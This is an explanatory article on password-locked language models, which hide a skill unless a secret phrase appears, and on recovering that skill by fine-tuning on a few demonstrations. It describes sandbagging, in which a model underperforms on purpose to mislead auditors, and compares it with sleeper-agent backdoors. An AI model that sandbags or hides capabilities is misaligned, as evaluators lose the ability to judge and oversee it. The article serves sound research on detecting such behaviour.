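# Unlocking password-locked language models with a few demonstrations

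## Password-locked models and what unlocking them measures

A password-locked model is a language model trained to perform well on some task only when the prompt contains a particular phrase, the password. Without the password, it imitates a weaker model. Researchers build these models to test elicitation methods, which are ways of getting a model to show the ability it has. Unlocking a model means recovering the hidden skill without using the password. The main method in this literature is a short round of further training on good worked answers, and on many tasks a handful of answers is enough.

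Companies that develop large language models test them for dangerous skills, in hacking or biology for instance, before deciding how to train and release them. A low score on such a test is hard to interpret. If a model solves only one in ten of the hard programming problems, it may be unable to solve the rest, or it may be able to solve them but score 10% because the evaluator used a bad prompt or the model is underperforming.

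Language models sometimes underperform by accident. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, cite an earlier finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. Deliberately performing below one's ability on a test or task is called sandbagging. A company could make its model sandbag to get past auditors, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions. A model that had acquired goals its developers never intended could also sandbag on its own initiative. Roger (2025), in *Eliciting the capabilities of scheming LLMs*, describes two possible consequences. A developer who underrates a model's hacking skill may deploy it behind weak security, and a model working on safety research could fail just often enough to make a promising direction look unproductive.

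The remedy tested here is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model further to reproduce given answers. Each training example, called a demonstration, pairs a task with an answer to imitate, such as a programming problem with a program that solves it. For each demonstration, the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the given answer more probable. It goes through the whole set this way, often many times.

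Roger expects fine-tuning to work against sandbagging because a model has a good deal of control over the words it produces but very little over how training changes its parameters. He cites refusals as a precedent. It is hard to get a model trained to refuse harmful requests to comply through clever prompting, but fine-tuning it on as few as ten harmful examples makes it comply.

But models can also learn new skills from fine-tuning, so if an evaluator fine-tunes a model of unknown ability and its score rises, the model may have recovered an old skill or learned a new one. If the score stays flat, the model may lack the skill, or the training may have failed to elicit it. Researchers can't resolve this by studying natural elicitation failures, because they know of only a few and rarely know what the model could have done. So Greenblatt and colleagues made models whose abilities they knew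 in advance.

### Exhibiting, possessing and hiding a capability

That required defining what it means for a model to have a skill it does not show. Greenblatt and colleagues describe their definitions as informal, but the rest of the literature relies on them.

A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality answers across a representative set of inputs for the task. It *possesses* the capability if it exhibits it under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the skill. For example, if the task is translating single words from French to English, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to imitate a professional translator but could not include a French–English dictionary. A capability is *hidden* from someone if there is a prompt that brings it out but that person does not know the prompt.

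Under this definition, whether a skill is hidden depends on who is looking for it, so the same model can hide a skill from an auditor but not from the engineer who holds the password. It is also hard to prove that a model lacks a skill, since someone may always find a better prompt. The definition concerns only prompts, so a model does not count as having a skill that no prompt brings out, even if a trivial amount of fine-tuning would produce it.

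### Building the lock

The recipe needs two sources of answers, called policies. The finished model learns to imitate the strong policy's good answers when the password is present and the weak policy's poor answers otherwise. Greenblatt and colleagues did this as follows for the programming task.

1. They took Deepseek-7B-Coder, an open model with seven billion parameters, and fine-tuned a copy of it on solutions written by GPT-4. This copy was the strong policy.
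2. They took Pythia-1B, a much smaller and weaker model, and fine-tuned it to imitate the strong policy. This was the weak policy. Without the extra training the small model often made no meaningful attempt at the task, and the experiment is meant to represent an evaluator who can at least get a model to try.
3. They took a fresh copy of Deepseek-7B-Coder and trained it on a dataset containing both kinds of answer. This became the locked model.

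The dataset in the last step has two parts. Write $P$ for the collection of problems, $x$ for a problem, $y$ for an answer, and $\text{pwd}$ for the password. Then

$$D_{\text{lock}} = \{(x,\, y) : x \sim P,\; y \sim \pi^{\text{weak}}(x)\} \;\cup\; \{(\text{pwd} + x + \text{pwd},\, y) : x \sim P,\; y \sim \pi^{\text{strong}}(x)\}$$

The first set pairs ordinary problems with answers from the weak policy, $\pi^{\text{weak}}$. The second pairs problems that have the password at both ends with answers from the strong policy, $\pi^{\text{strong}}$. The sign $\sim$ means "drawn from". Both sets draw their problems from the same collection, so only the password predicts whether a good or a poor answer follows. Training ran for eight passes, with a new answer from each policy for every problem on every pass, and the algorithm trained the model only on the answers, not on the problem text.

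The default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", which could pass for part of an exam paper. Greenblatt and colleagues tried others and found only very minor differences. The formula shows the weak examples with nothing added, but only 20% of them had no password. The other 80% carried a decoy, a wrong password from a fixed list that included "Password: 1234", remarks about swordfish, chess openings and random strings of letters and digits. The decoys probably help because, without them, a model could learn the much looser rule that any stray sentence around the problem calls for a good answer, and an evaluator might then unlock it by accident.

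The resulting lock was reasonably specific. In the conference version of the paper, Greenblatt and colleagues tried to raise the locked model's mathematics score by prompting alone. Only prompts very close to the real password worked. Including up to ten solved examples in the prompt did not help, and neither did two well-known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's training). They had made no special effort to harden the models against jailbreaks, so these tests only check that the lock is not flimsy.

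The experimenters split each task's problems into separate sets, with 10% for training the weak policy, 40% for locking, 30% for unlocking and 20% for the final scoring. The unlocking demonstrations also came from a different source than the answers used for locking. For code, they were GPT-4 solutions instead of the strong policy's own. An evaluator facing an unfamiliar model would not have samples of its best behaviour to train on, so using such samples would have made the test too easy.

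### What the password gives the experimenter

The experimenter uses the password to take a reference measurement, not to unlock the model. Before unlocking the model, the experimenter runs it on the test problems with and without the password. The score with the password shows that the skill is still in the model. In the talk *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation*, Krasheninnikov (2024), one of the paper's authors, says the design is attractive because researchers know the capability is there, so they know what to aim for and can tell whether an elicitation method has succeeded.

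Later work has kept the convention. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) calls the score with the password the topline, the score without it the suppressed level, and the difference between them the gap. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) treats the password as a ground-truth ceiling for elicitation, on the grounds that in its locked model the password restores the original model's performance almost perfectly. (A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately given a problematic behaviour so that they can study it. Password-locked models are one example.)

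These two reference points allow a simple measure of success, the share of the gap closed:

$$\text{share of the gap closed} = \frac{\text{score after training} - \text{locked score}}{\text{score with password} - \text{locked score}}$$

In an invented example, a locked model solves 10% of problems without the password and 50% with it. After fine-tuning on a few demonstrations, it solves 46% without the password. Training has therefore recovered 36 of the 40 points, or 90% of the gap, a nearly complete recovery that would not be apparent from the 46% score alone.

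The ratio helps when comparing tasks with different floors and ceilings, but noise in the scores moves it a lot when the gap between floor and ceiling is small. If the locked score were 40% and the ceiling 50%, an error of one point in the final score would shift the ratio by ten percentage points. The ratio can also exceed 100%, which would suggest that the training had added something the password does not bring out. Greenblatt and colleagues instead report raw correctness, the proportion of problems for which the model's most likely answer is right, and plot it between the two reference lines.

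The ceiling, which is the score with the password, is also measured on the locked model rather than on the model it came from. If locking damages the skill, this score falls and unlocking looks more complete than it is.

Even a perfect score on a locked model would show only that a method reveals skills that some prompt could already reach. It would not show how much more dangerous a model might become with new tools or a large training run. Greenblatt and colleagues also acknowledge that the result depends on both the strength of the elicitation method and how well they locked the model. A high share of the gap closed can therefore mean either a good method or a poor lock.

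### Where the idea came from

Fabien Roger, then at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed password-locked models in a 2023 forum post, *Password-locked models*. He wanted to use them to check whether capability tests work on models that "aren't trying", and to find out how well a company could conceal what its models can do. He also suggested occasionally giving an evaluation team a locked model without telling them, to see whether they would estimate its abilities correctly.

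The post makes three empirical claims about how a locked model fares under different tests:

- Under prompting, it can look much less capable than it is.
- Under reinforcement learning, it sometimes can. (In reinforcement learning the model produces its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely.)
- Under supervised fine-tuning on high-quality demonstrations, it cannot.

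Only the reinforcement learning claim came with experiments, one for each outcome. In the harder one, Roger trained small Pythia models to add up single-digit numbers. In the training data, sums of two to six numbers always had correct solutions, but sums of seven to ten had them only with the password. Without it, the solutions left out every number from the seventh on. Reinforcement learning without the password barely improved accuracy on the long sums in any of the four models. Roger thought it might have worked on this task with more training time and expertise, but was confident that someone could build a similar task on which it would fail.

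The easy task was writing product reviews with as high a star rating as possible. The models soon collapsed into generic praise such as "excellent product" and received top ratings. A model with no lock, trained on reviews of three stars or fewer, did the same, so the result reflects how easy the task was more than it reflects the effect of locks.

The most important claim here, about supervised fine-tuning, was a prediction. Roger wrote that he would be surprised if fine-tuning on high-quality answers didn't unlock the model extremely quickly. In a reply under the post, he added that he was running the experiment, with many passes over very few samples (eight, for example), and that preliminary results suggested that unlocking was very easy. The 2024 paper grew out of this work.

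A commenter asked why anyone should train a lock when a few lines of code could check for the password and switch between a good model and a bad one. Roger answered that an inspector with access to the code would see the password check but couldn't read a lock inside the parameters, and that a company could delete the training data. He was fairly open to using the hand-coded version for worst-case tests, provided that training could still affect the routing. He preferred a trained lock for studying how training changes a model, which is the purpose of most of the later experiments.

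Roger also noted that if a test fails to reveal a locked model's skill, a capable deceptive model could presumably defeat it too. Success is much weaker evidence that the test would work on a deceptive model, whose skill may be harder to elicit. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) applies the same caution to its own positive results.

### The contrast with backdoors

A password-locked model, whose behaviour changes when it sees a secret phrase, resembles a model with a backdoor, also known as a Trojan. In the usual backdoor attack, someone plants a trigger in a model, typically by adding poisoned examples to its training data. The model behaves normally until the trigger appears and then does something its developer never wanted. In a password-locked model, the password is the trigger, but it switches on the good behaviour, which the evaluator wants to see with or without the password.

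Many standard defences against backdoors are useless for password-locked models, because the evaluator wants to bring out the hidden behaviour rather than remove it. Roger notes that a defender against backdoors can usually rely on a clean set of inputs, on which the model does only what it should, and can train the model to suppress odd behaviour elsewhere. A locked model has no clean set, and the evaluator wants the odd behaviour to spread to all inputs. Other defences search the training data, or the inputs arriving in use, for poisoned examples. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that these cannot help either, since the evaluator never sees an example of the model's strong behaviour.

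The most closely related work is *Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), which used backdoored models to study whether safety training removes deceptive behaviour. In both experiments, the people doing the training don't have the trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* they want to change what the model does when the trigger is present, so they must fix behaviour on inputs they cannot produce. Greenblatt and colleagues want to change what a locked model does when the password is absent, which should be much easier because the evaluator can train directly on the kind of prompt where the model does badly. Successful unlocking therefore gives little reason to think the same training would remove a backdoor.

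## Laboratory tests of how many demonstrations suffice

On three of the four tasks that Greenblatt and colleagues tested, fine-tuning on four demonstrations worked almost as well as fine-tuning on 512, and a single demonstration often produced most of the improvement. The fourth task, answering multiple-choice questions, required a few hundred. The tests used open models from 2023 and early 2024 with about seven billion parameters. These were small even then, so the counts may not hold for larger models.

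### The four tasks

In the code task, the model writes a program that solves a short exercise. Greenblatt and colleagues took the exercises from two public collections, APPS and MBPP, and had GPT-4-Turbo rewrite them for C++. They dropped the competition-level exercises and any that GPT-4 could not solve. A program counts as correct if it produces the expected outputs within half a second.

MATH is a benchmark of competition mathematics problems, for which the model writes out its reasoning and then a final answer.

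In the critique task, the model explains what is wrong with a faulty program. GPT-4 wrote the reference critiques by adding a mistake to each of its own correct solutions from the code task and explaining the mistake. A new critique passes if its embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, is similar enough to the embedding of the reference critique.

MMLU is a large set of four-option exam questions on subjects from law to biology. The model answered with a single letter, without reasoning first. Every prompt included one solved question in both locking and testing, so the locked model had learned to answer badly even right after a correct example.

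| Task | Problems | Locked model | Weak policy built from | Strong policy | Demonstrations for unlocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code generation | 3,837 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | Deepseek-7B-Coder, fine-tuned on GPT-4 solutions | GPT-4 solutions |
| MATH | 12,500 | Deepseek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B | Deepseek-7B-Math, with no extra training | GPT-4 solutions |
| Code critiques | 3,726 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | Deepseek-7B-Coder, fine-tuned on reference critiques and then trained by reinforcement learning | Reference critiques |
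| MMLU | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | The benchmark's correct answers | The benchmark's correct answers |

The final 20% of the 10/40/30/20 split described above comes to about 770 test problems for code, 2,500 for MATH, 750 for critiques and 3,100 for MMLU. The model answers them at temperature 0, so it always picks the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word). Each reported score averages three training runs with different random seeds.

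Small differences along the curves are hard to detect with the smaller test sets. On 770 problems, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, so a difference of a point or two between four demonstrations and 64 could easily be due to chance.

### Training on the same few answers hundreds of times

Greenblatt and colleagues found that many passes over the demonstrations worked best. For a set of $k$ demonstrations, they tried three amounts of training:

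$$\text{passes} \in \begin{cases} \{256/k,\; 512/k,\; 1024/k\} & \text{if } k < 256 \\ \{1,\; 2,\; 4\} & \text{if } k \geq 256 \end{cases}$$

With fewer than 256 demonstrations, the model is trained on 256, 512 or 1,024 examples in total, counting repeats. Training may therefore use a single demonstration 1,024 times, or each of eight demonstrations 128 times.

So "one demonstration suffices" means that an evaluator needs to find or write only one good answer, not that one small update to the parameters is enough. Training still takes little compute. A run on one of the text-writing tasks took about an hour on a single H100 graphics processor, and most of that time was spent scoring the results.

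Scores on new problems rose, even though a model trained on the same program a thousand times could simply memorize it. Memorization would not raise those scores, so the training must have changed something more general. A plausible explanation is that the locked model can already write good answers and only has to learn to do so without the password.

The rule also gives a model with one demonstration as much training as a model with 128, so any difference between them comes from the variety of the examples. But from 256 demonstrations upwards, the amount of training grows with the number of demonstrations. It can reach 2,048 examples at 512 demonstrations, and can exceed 16,000 at the roughly 4,100 demonstrations tried on MMLU.

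For each task and number of demonstrations, Greenblatt and colleagues reported whichever of three amounts of training gave the highest average score on the test problems. This biases the results upwards, since the highest of three noisy scores tends to be a lucky one. If all three amounts were equally good and their scores had independent errors of one point, the highest would exceed the true value by about 0.85 points on average. The real bias should be smaller, because the three scores come from the same test problems and so share some of their error. This hardly matters for a rise of 40 points, but it matters a little more for the claim that unlocked models reach the ceiling, since the score with the password was not chosen as the best of three.

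Stopping training at the best point also requires a set of problems that the evaluator can grade, which the count of demonstrations leaves out. Anyone running a capability test has such a set, and someone who wants to know a model's highest possible score may reasonably try several amounts of training and keep the best result. But on MMLU, a question with its correct answer is itself a demonstration, so an evaluator who has 3,100 of them has no reason to train on only 16.

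### How many demonstrations each task needed

Greenblatt and colleagues plot their scores without listing them, so the percentages here are approximate readings from the graphs.

| Task | Score without password | Score with password | Where more demonstrations stop helping much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code generation | about 10% | about 50% | 1 to 4, close to the ceiling |
| MATH | about 3% | about 45% | 1 to 4, close to the ceiling |
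| Code critiques | about 10% | about 40% | 1 to 4, clearly below the ceiling |
| MMLU | about 35% | 60 to 65% | a few hundred, close to the ceiling |

Greenblatt and colleagues write that a single demonstration is often enough to recover most of the hidden performance when the answer is a long text. Krasheninnikov was a little more cautious in his talk, saying that eight examples recover most of the performance on MATH. The word "often" matters because each point is based on three runs, so the one-demonstration score for a task rests on at most three examples. An evaluator who picked a bad example might do worse.

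The number of demonstrations needed barely depends on which weak model the locked model imitates. Greenblatt and colleagues repeated the experiment using Pythia models from 400 million to seven billion parameters, Stable Zephyr 2B and Llama 7B as the weak model, and the curves stayed much the same. Models locked to imitate a policy that produces random tokens needed slightly more demonstrations.

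The counts don't depend on having a literal password either. In one variant, the model learned to solve mathematics problems well in English and badly in Spanish, with a different notation for formulas in the Spanish version. A few good Spanish solutions were enough to unlock it, even though it had never seen a good Spanish solution during locking. The reverse arrangement worked as well. (Two controls did move the numbers: training on the weak policy's own answers raised some scores slightly, and small models locked from scratch took two to four times as many demonstrations.)

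### Why multiple-choice questions take more

In a forum post about the paper, Roger and Greenblatt suggest that MMLU needs more demonstrations because each one carries little information. Each answer is one of four letters, or at most two bits. Greenblatt and colleagues add that such an answer is easy to memorise.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how large the difference could be. If the strong policy gives the correct letter a probability of 60% and the weak policy gives it 35%, one correct answer favours the strong policy by a factor of only 1.7. If the strong policy is 5% more likely than the weak one to write each token of a 200-token program, the whole program favours the strong policy by a factor of $1.05^{200}$, or about 17,000. Matching that would take about 18 correct multiple-choice answers. About a third of the questions would also teach the locked model nothing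 new, because it already answers them correctly.

The explanation is plausible, but one of the paper's variations counts against it. Greenblatt and colleagues also unlocked the MMLU model with "soft labels", where each demonstration gives a probability for all four options instead of naming one letter. The probabilities came from a copy of Mistral-7B trained on other MMLU questions. A soft label carries more information than a letter, so fewer questions should have been enough, but the results did not change meaningfully. This is weak evidence, because soft labels from a model that gets many questions wrong are also less accurate than the official answers, and the two effects could have cancelled out.

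The MMLU models with few demonstrations may also have trained too little to undo the lock, regardless of how much information the demonstrations contained. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, was ten times lower for MMLU than for the other tasks. The researchers used the Lion optimiser, which moves nearly every parameter by the same fixed amount at each step, so an MMLU step was only about a tenth as large. Locking used the same low rate but ran over roughly 99,000 examples, while unlocking with a small set used at most 1,024.

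The other difference is the total amount of training, which starts to grow at 256 demonstrations. The MMLU model approaches its ceiling at about the same point, so some of the apparent benefit of more questions may come from more training steps. Short answers probably do explain part of the difference. Measuring how much would require rerunning MMLU with the same learning rate as the other tasks and the same total amount of training at every set size.

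### Why critiques stop short of the ceiling

On critiques, training on a few demonstrations raised the score about as much as training on hundreds did, but the score stayed well below what the model achieved with the password. The authors attribute this gap to the demonstrations. The strong policy learned to write critiques partly through reinforcement learning, which produced better-scoring critiques than fine-tuning on the reference critiques ever did. A model trained only on reference critiques has a hard time imitating them and scores about as well as that kind of fine-tuning usually does.

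Greenblatt and colleagues tested this by unlocking the model with critiques from the strong policy itself, and the score came very close to the ceiling. This is good evidence that the lock was not what had limited the model, since demonstrations the model could easily produce were enough to undo the same lock.

The missing points may not all reflect skill at finding bugs. Reinforcement learning rewarded the strong policy for the similarity between its critique and the reference, measured with the same embeddings that the researchers later used for grading. Some of its lead may therefore come from learning to write text that scores well. The researchers set the pass mark at a similarity of 0.8 by labelling 50 critiques by hand, 25 from Pythia-1B and 25 from Deepseek-7B. The paper describes no similar check on critiques from a model trained to raise that score. If the grading overrates such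 critiques, the ceiling is too high and the unlocking was more complete than it looks.

An evaluator without strong-policy answers to try would see the score climb quickly and then level off, as it does on code, and would have no way to know the model could do better.

### When a weaker model writes the demonstrations

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried lower-quality demonstrations, using answers from Llama 7B, a model that is worse at these tasks than the locked model is with its password. Training on these answers made the locked model better than Llama 7B but left it below its ceiling, often far below. Adding more of these answers did not close the gap.

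They attribute the score above Llama 7B to weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's answers outperforms the weaker model. Llama 7B's mistakes may be too hard to copy exactly, in which case the locked model would learn the general aim of answering the question and solve some problems that Llama 7B gets wrong.

If so, a model that could more easily copy those mistakes should stay closer to its teacher. In a relevant experiment, Greenblatt and colleagues trained "adversarial" locked models with two passwords, one for the strong policy and one for a policy of intermediate quality, such as Llama 7B or Pythia 3B. Without a password, these models still imitated the weak policy. The researchers then fine-tuned them on intermediate-quality answers without a password.

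The adversarial models matched the intermediate policy faster and more closely than ordinary locked models did, because they had already been trained to perform at that level. In ordinary locked models, the score sometimes rose above the intermediate level early in training and then fell back as the imitation improved, but this effect was small and occurred only on MATH with Llama 7B's answers. An evaluator therefore can't count on seeing full performance, even briefly, while training a model on mediocre demonstrations.

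This matters for developers who use an older model to write demonstrations for a newer one. Greenblatt and colleagues cite as an example Anthropic's 2024 evaluation of Claude 3 for skills related to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. Judging by the Llama 7B results, such a test could miss much of what the newer model can do, even with thousands of demonstrations, so its result is better read as a minimum estimate of the model's ability.

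It is hard to say how much a real test would miss. An earlier Claude model may have been closer to Claude 3 than Llama 7B was to the locked models' ceilings. Llama 7B's answers were also often wrong, and an evaluator who can check answers could discard the wrong ones before training. GPT-4's answers on MATH were presumably not all right either, since the paper mentions a filter for correctness only in the code task, yet the locked model came close to its ceiling on MATH. Occasional errors seem to do little harm, but training on answers that are mostly wrong teaches the model to give wrong answers.

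### Grades without demonstrations

Sometimes an evaluator can recognise a good answer but can't produce one. For example, a test suite can check a program that nobody on the team could have written. For this case, Greenblatt and colleagues used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one.

Their simplest method that worked was expert iteration, which repeats the following round 50 times:

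1. The current model writes one answer to each of 640 problems.
2. A grader scores the answers, and the researchers keep the best 64, choosing at random among ties.
3. They fine-tune the model on those 64 answers, and the result becomes the current model.

The full procedure uses 32,000 graded attempts. It works because even a model that usually answers badly gets some answers right by chance, and training on those makes similar answers more common in the next round.

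Because the reward is only 0 or 1, "the best 64" of 640 answers can include wrong ones. A locked model that solves 10% of the problems produces just enough correct answers to fill the training set. A model that solves 3%, about the locked score on MATH, produces around 19, and the other 45 are wrong answers picked at random. Training on those mostly reinforces the model's existing behavior. If the model never gets anything right, all 64 answers are wrong and the round achieves nothing.

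The other method was iterated direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains on pairs of answers to the same problem $x$, a better one $y^+$ and a worse one $y^-$, by reducing the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

$\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from the start of the round, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the model makes the better answer more likely and the worse answer less likely, relative to the frozen copy. The constant $\beta$, set to 0.1 here, controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the frozen copy.

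In each of 12 rounds, the current model wrote two answers to each of about 1,100 problems, for a total of about 26,000 answers. Only pairs with one right and one wrong answer are useful. If the model solves every problem with the same probability $p$, the chance of such a pair is $2p(1-p)$, which is 18% when $p$ is 10% but under 6% when $p$ is 3%. Differences in difficulty between real problems lower these figures, because the model tends to get easy ones right twice and hard ones wrong twice.

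Both methods therefore depend on how often the locked model succeeds without its password, which the weak policy largely determines. Roger had predicted in *Password-locked models* that reinforcement learning would succeed or fail depending on exploration, meaning whether the model ever happens to try good answers, and the experiments supported this. With a good enough weak policy, expert iteration and iterated DPO recovered most of the hidden performance on code and critiques. They did worse on MATH, where the weak policy, Pythia-1B, is very bad. When the weak policy produced random tokens, reinforcement learning could not find good answers to reinforce.

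Greenblatt and colleagues ran two comparisons without repeated exploration. In one, they fine-tuned the locked model on the best answers from the weak policy, which never improved between rounds. In the other, they ran DPO on pairs that all came from the original locked model. Roger and Greenblatt stress that only the iterated methods are true reinforcement learning, because in those methods the improved model writes the next batch of answers. The team also tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, but had trouble getting it to work.

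Finer grades made training somewhat faster for both critiques and code. For critiques, the researchers used the similarity score itself as the reward instead of a pass or fail. For code, they asked GPT-3.5-Turbo to rate each solution from 1 to 5, but the code scores eventually got worse because the highest-rated solutions were not always correct.

The locks may also have made exploration easier than it would be in other models. Every weak policy except the random one had learned from the strong policy's answers, so even its poor attempts were the right kind of answer. Greenblatt and colleagues caution that a model with a naturally hidden skill might never produce the partial successes that reinforcement learning needs.

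An evaluator can supply some of those successes with mediocre demonstrations. The researchers took models locked to imitate Pythia-1B, fine-tuned them on just 16 answers from a somewhat better model, either Stable Zephyr 2B or Pythia 7B, and then started reinforcement learning. This often produced high scores in fewer steps than reinforcement learning alone. The demonstrations were too poor to unlock a model by themselves, but they were good enough to get it exploring.

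The researchers compared eight passes over the 16 answers with 64 and found it better to stop initial training earlier than the scores at that stage would suggest. They do not establish why, but a likely reason is that long training on a few answers makes the model's attempts more alike, so reinforcement learning has fewer chance successes to build on.

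## Laboratory tests of transfer to domains without demonstrations

An evaluator may have good answers for only some of a model's possible hidden abilities. A biologist might be able to write demonstrations for undergraduate questions but not for the research-level ones that matter most in a test for dangerous skills. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore tested whether demonstrations from one domain also unlock performance in others. Within mathematics, and between mathematics and programming, 512 demonstrations from a single domain worked about as well as 512 drawn from all of them. On multiple-choice questions, the result depended on which field the demonstrations came from.

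### How the tests divided the problems

The researchers locked a model on a broad set of problems and then fine-tuned it, without the password, on good answers from one part of that set. They write the condition as

$$\operatorname{supp}(\mathcal{D}_{\text{elicit}}) \subsetneq \operatorname{supp}(\mathcal{D}_{\text{lock}})$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_{\text{lock}}$ is the distribution of problems on which they locked the model, and $\mathcal{D}_{\text{elicit}}$ is the one that supplies the demonstrations. The support of a distribution is the set of problems it can produce. Every demonstration therefore comes from the area the lock covers, but part of that area supplies no demonstrations.

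They divided the problems in four ways:

- **MATH by subject.** The groups were algebra (including prealgebra and intermediate algebra), geometry (including precalculus), and numbers (number theory, counting and probability).
- **MATH by difficulty.** The benchmark grades its problems from level 1 to level 5. The researchers merged the two easiest levels, which left four groups.
- **MMLU by field.** They sorted the 57 subjects into STEM (18 subjects), biology (13, including medicine and psychology), law and business (7), and a miscellaneous group (19, including history, economics and philosophy). The prompt named the field of each question.
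- **Code against MATH.** They locked a single model on both tasks and unlocked it with demonstrations from one.

The merging was meant to produce a few balanced, clearly distinct groups. A model that can't tell two domains apart could hardly hide its skill in one while showing it in the other, so transfer between them would mean little.

The difficulty split is a small-scale version of a problem evaluators may face with very capable models, where people can write good answers only to the easier questions. But levels 1 and 5 of MATH both consist of school competition problems, and GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations at every level, so the groups differ only modestly.

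### Results when all domains share a password

The scores in this table are approximate readings from the graphs. The third column gives a range that contains the scores with the password, after training on all domains, and after training on one domain.

| Split | Score without password | Score with password or after unlocking | Expected score with no transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH by subject | 3% | 45 to 46% | 17% |
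| MATH by difficulty | 4% | 49 to 51% | 16% |
| MMLU by field | 35% | 50 to 60% | 41% |
| Code against MATH | 5% | 28 to 30% | 17% |

Each score is an average over all the groups in a split, including the one that supplied the demonstrations. The average could therefore rise without any transfer, for example if training on algebra unlocked algebra but not geometry. The last column shows what the average would be if the trained group reached the ceiling and the others did not change, assuming that all groups have the same floor and ceiling. The measured scores are far above this value on three of the splits, so most of the improvement on those splits must have come from groups without demonstrations.

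Greenblatt and colleagues describe transfer within MATH as perfect and not very surprising. A single demonstration, which can only come from one subject and one difficulty level, had already restored most of the hidden performance on the whole benchmark.

Transfer between code and MATH is more surprising. A C++ program and a written solution to a mathematics problem look very different, so the training can't have worked merely by showing the model the right format. The ceiling of about 30% is low, though, compared with the roughly 50% on code and 45% on MATH reached by models locked on one task alone. This is probably because each of those models specialised in a single task, whereas here one model had to do both.

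On MMLU, the scores after training on a single field varied. Greenblatt and colleagues do not explain why, and it is unclear whether transfer failed or whether questions from some fields are poorer training material. The model needed a few hundred demonstrations even when they came from every field, so 512 from one field may be barely enough if the model learns less from that field's questions. If the lowest average was near 50%, training on that field closed about 60% of the gap between the locked score and a 60% ceiling, and part of that gain came from questions in the field itself.

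On MATH, by contrast, 512 demonstrations is over a hundred times more than the number needed to unlock the model, so even quite inefficient transfer could look perfect. To address this, a separate analysis in the paper's appendix uses fewer demonstrations, and it also leaves the trained domain out of the average. It covers transfer between MATH subjects, between MMLU fields, and between code and MATH, as well as a model locked on mathematics problems in both English and Spanish. Greenblatt and colleagues report strong transfer even with few demonstrations. In their post, Roger and Greenblatt make the stronger claim that demonstrations from one subdomain are roughly as efficient as demonstrations from the full distribution.

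This matters most for tasks where the model writes out a solution. On MMLU, a few demonstrations barely improve performance even in the field they come from, so there is little improvement to transfer to other fields.

The error bars in this analysis may be too narrow. For an average over $K$ other domains, the researchers compute the uncertainty as

$$s = \frac{1}{K}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{K} s_i^2}$$

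where $s_i$ is the uncertainty for domain $i$. The formula assumes that errors in different domains are independent. But each training run produces one model, which the researchers then score on every domain, and a run that goes well in one domain probably goes well in the others. With three domains and an uncertainty of two points in each, the formula gives 1.2 points. If the errors moved together completely, the right figure would be two. This is too small to threaten the results on MATH or code, but it could matter for comparisons between MMLU fields.

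### One password for each domain

With a single password, the locked model only has to learn one rule: give good answers if the password is there. It is then no great surprise that undoing the rule in algebra undoes it in geometry. To make transfer harder, Greenblatt and colleagues also trained models with a different password for each domain. If $d(x)$ is the domain of problem $x$, and $p_{d(x)}$ is the password for that domain, the model learned to imitate

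$$\pi(x) = \begin{cases} \pi^{\text{strong}}(x) & \text{if the prompt contains } p_{d(x)} \\ \pi^{\text{weak}}(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The second line includes prompts with another domain's password. For instance, the model learned to answer a law question badly when the prompt contained the biology password.

This should keep the locks separate because the model has now learned a way of behaving in which it is good at biology and bad at everything else. Suppose an evaluator fine-tunes it on correct biology answers without a password. The model could fit these demonstrations perfectly either by acting as though the biology password were always there, which would leave its law answers poor, or by answering correctly in every field. The outcome therefore depends on how the model tends to generalise.

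The models generalised broadly. Greenblatt and colleagues found that transfer was roughly as strong as with a shared password, including with few demonstrations. The scores below are again approximate and averaged over all groups.

| Split | No password, shared lock | No password, separate locks | With password or after unlocking, separate locks | Expected score with no transfer, separate locks |
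|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH by subject | 3% | 3% | 44 to 46% | 17% |
| MATH by difficulty | 4% | 31% | 48 to 50% | 36% |
| MMLU by field | 35% | 39% | 56 to 58% | 44% |
| Code against MATH | 5% | 5% | 25 to 30% | 16% |

The separate locks worked less well than the shared ones. Greenblatt and colleagues note that models with separate locks did better without the password and worse with it, especially when the domains were hard to distinguish. Difficulty levels are the clearest case, because a model that can't tell a level 3 problem from a level 4 problem can't tell whether the password fits. The model locked by difficulty level solved 31% of the problems without the password, so only about 18 of the original 46 points were still hidden. Its recovery is weak evidence about whether training in one domain can open a separate lock in another, because the model had barely learned separate locks.

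The damage was milder on MMLU. The score without the password rose by about four points and the ceiling fell, so the gap between them was smaller and any failure of transfer would be harder to see. The unlocked scores seem to lie closer together than under the shared password, whereas they should have spread out if separate passwords had prevented transfer between fields.

The best evidence comes from the tests between MATH subjects and between code and MATH. In both, the model scored as low without a password as it did under the shared lock, and transfer still took place.

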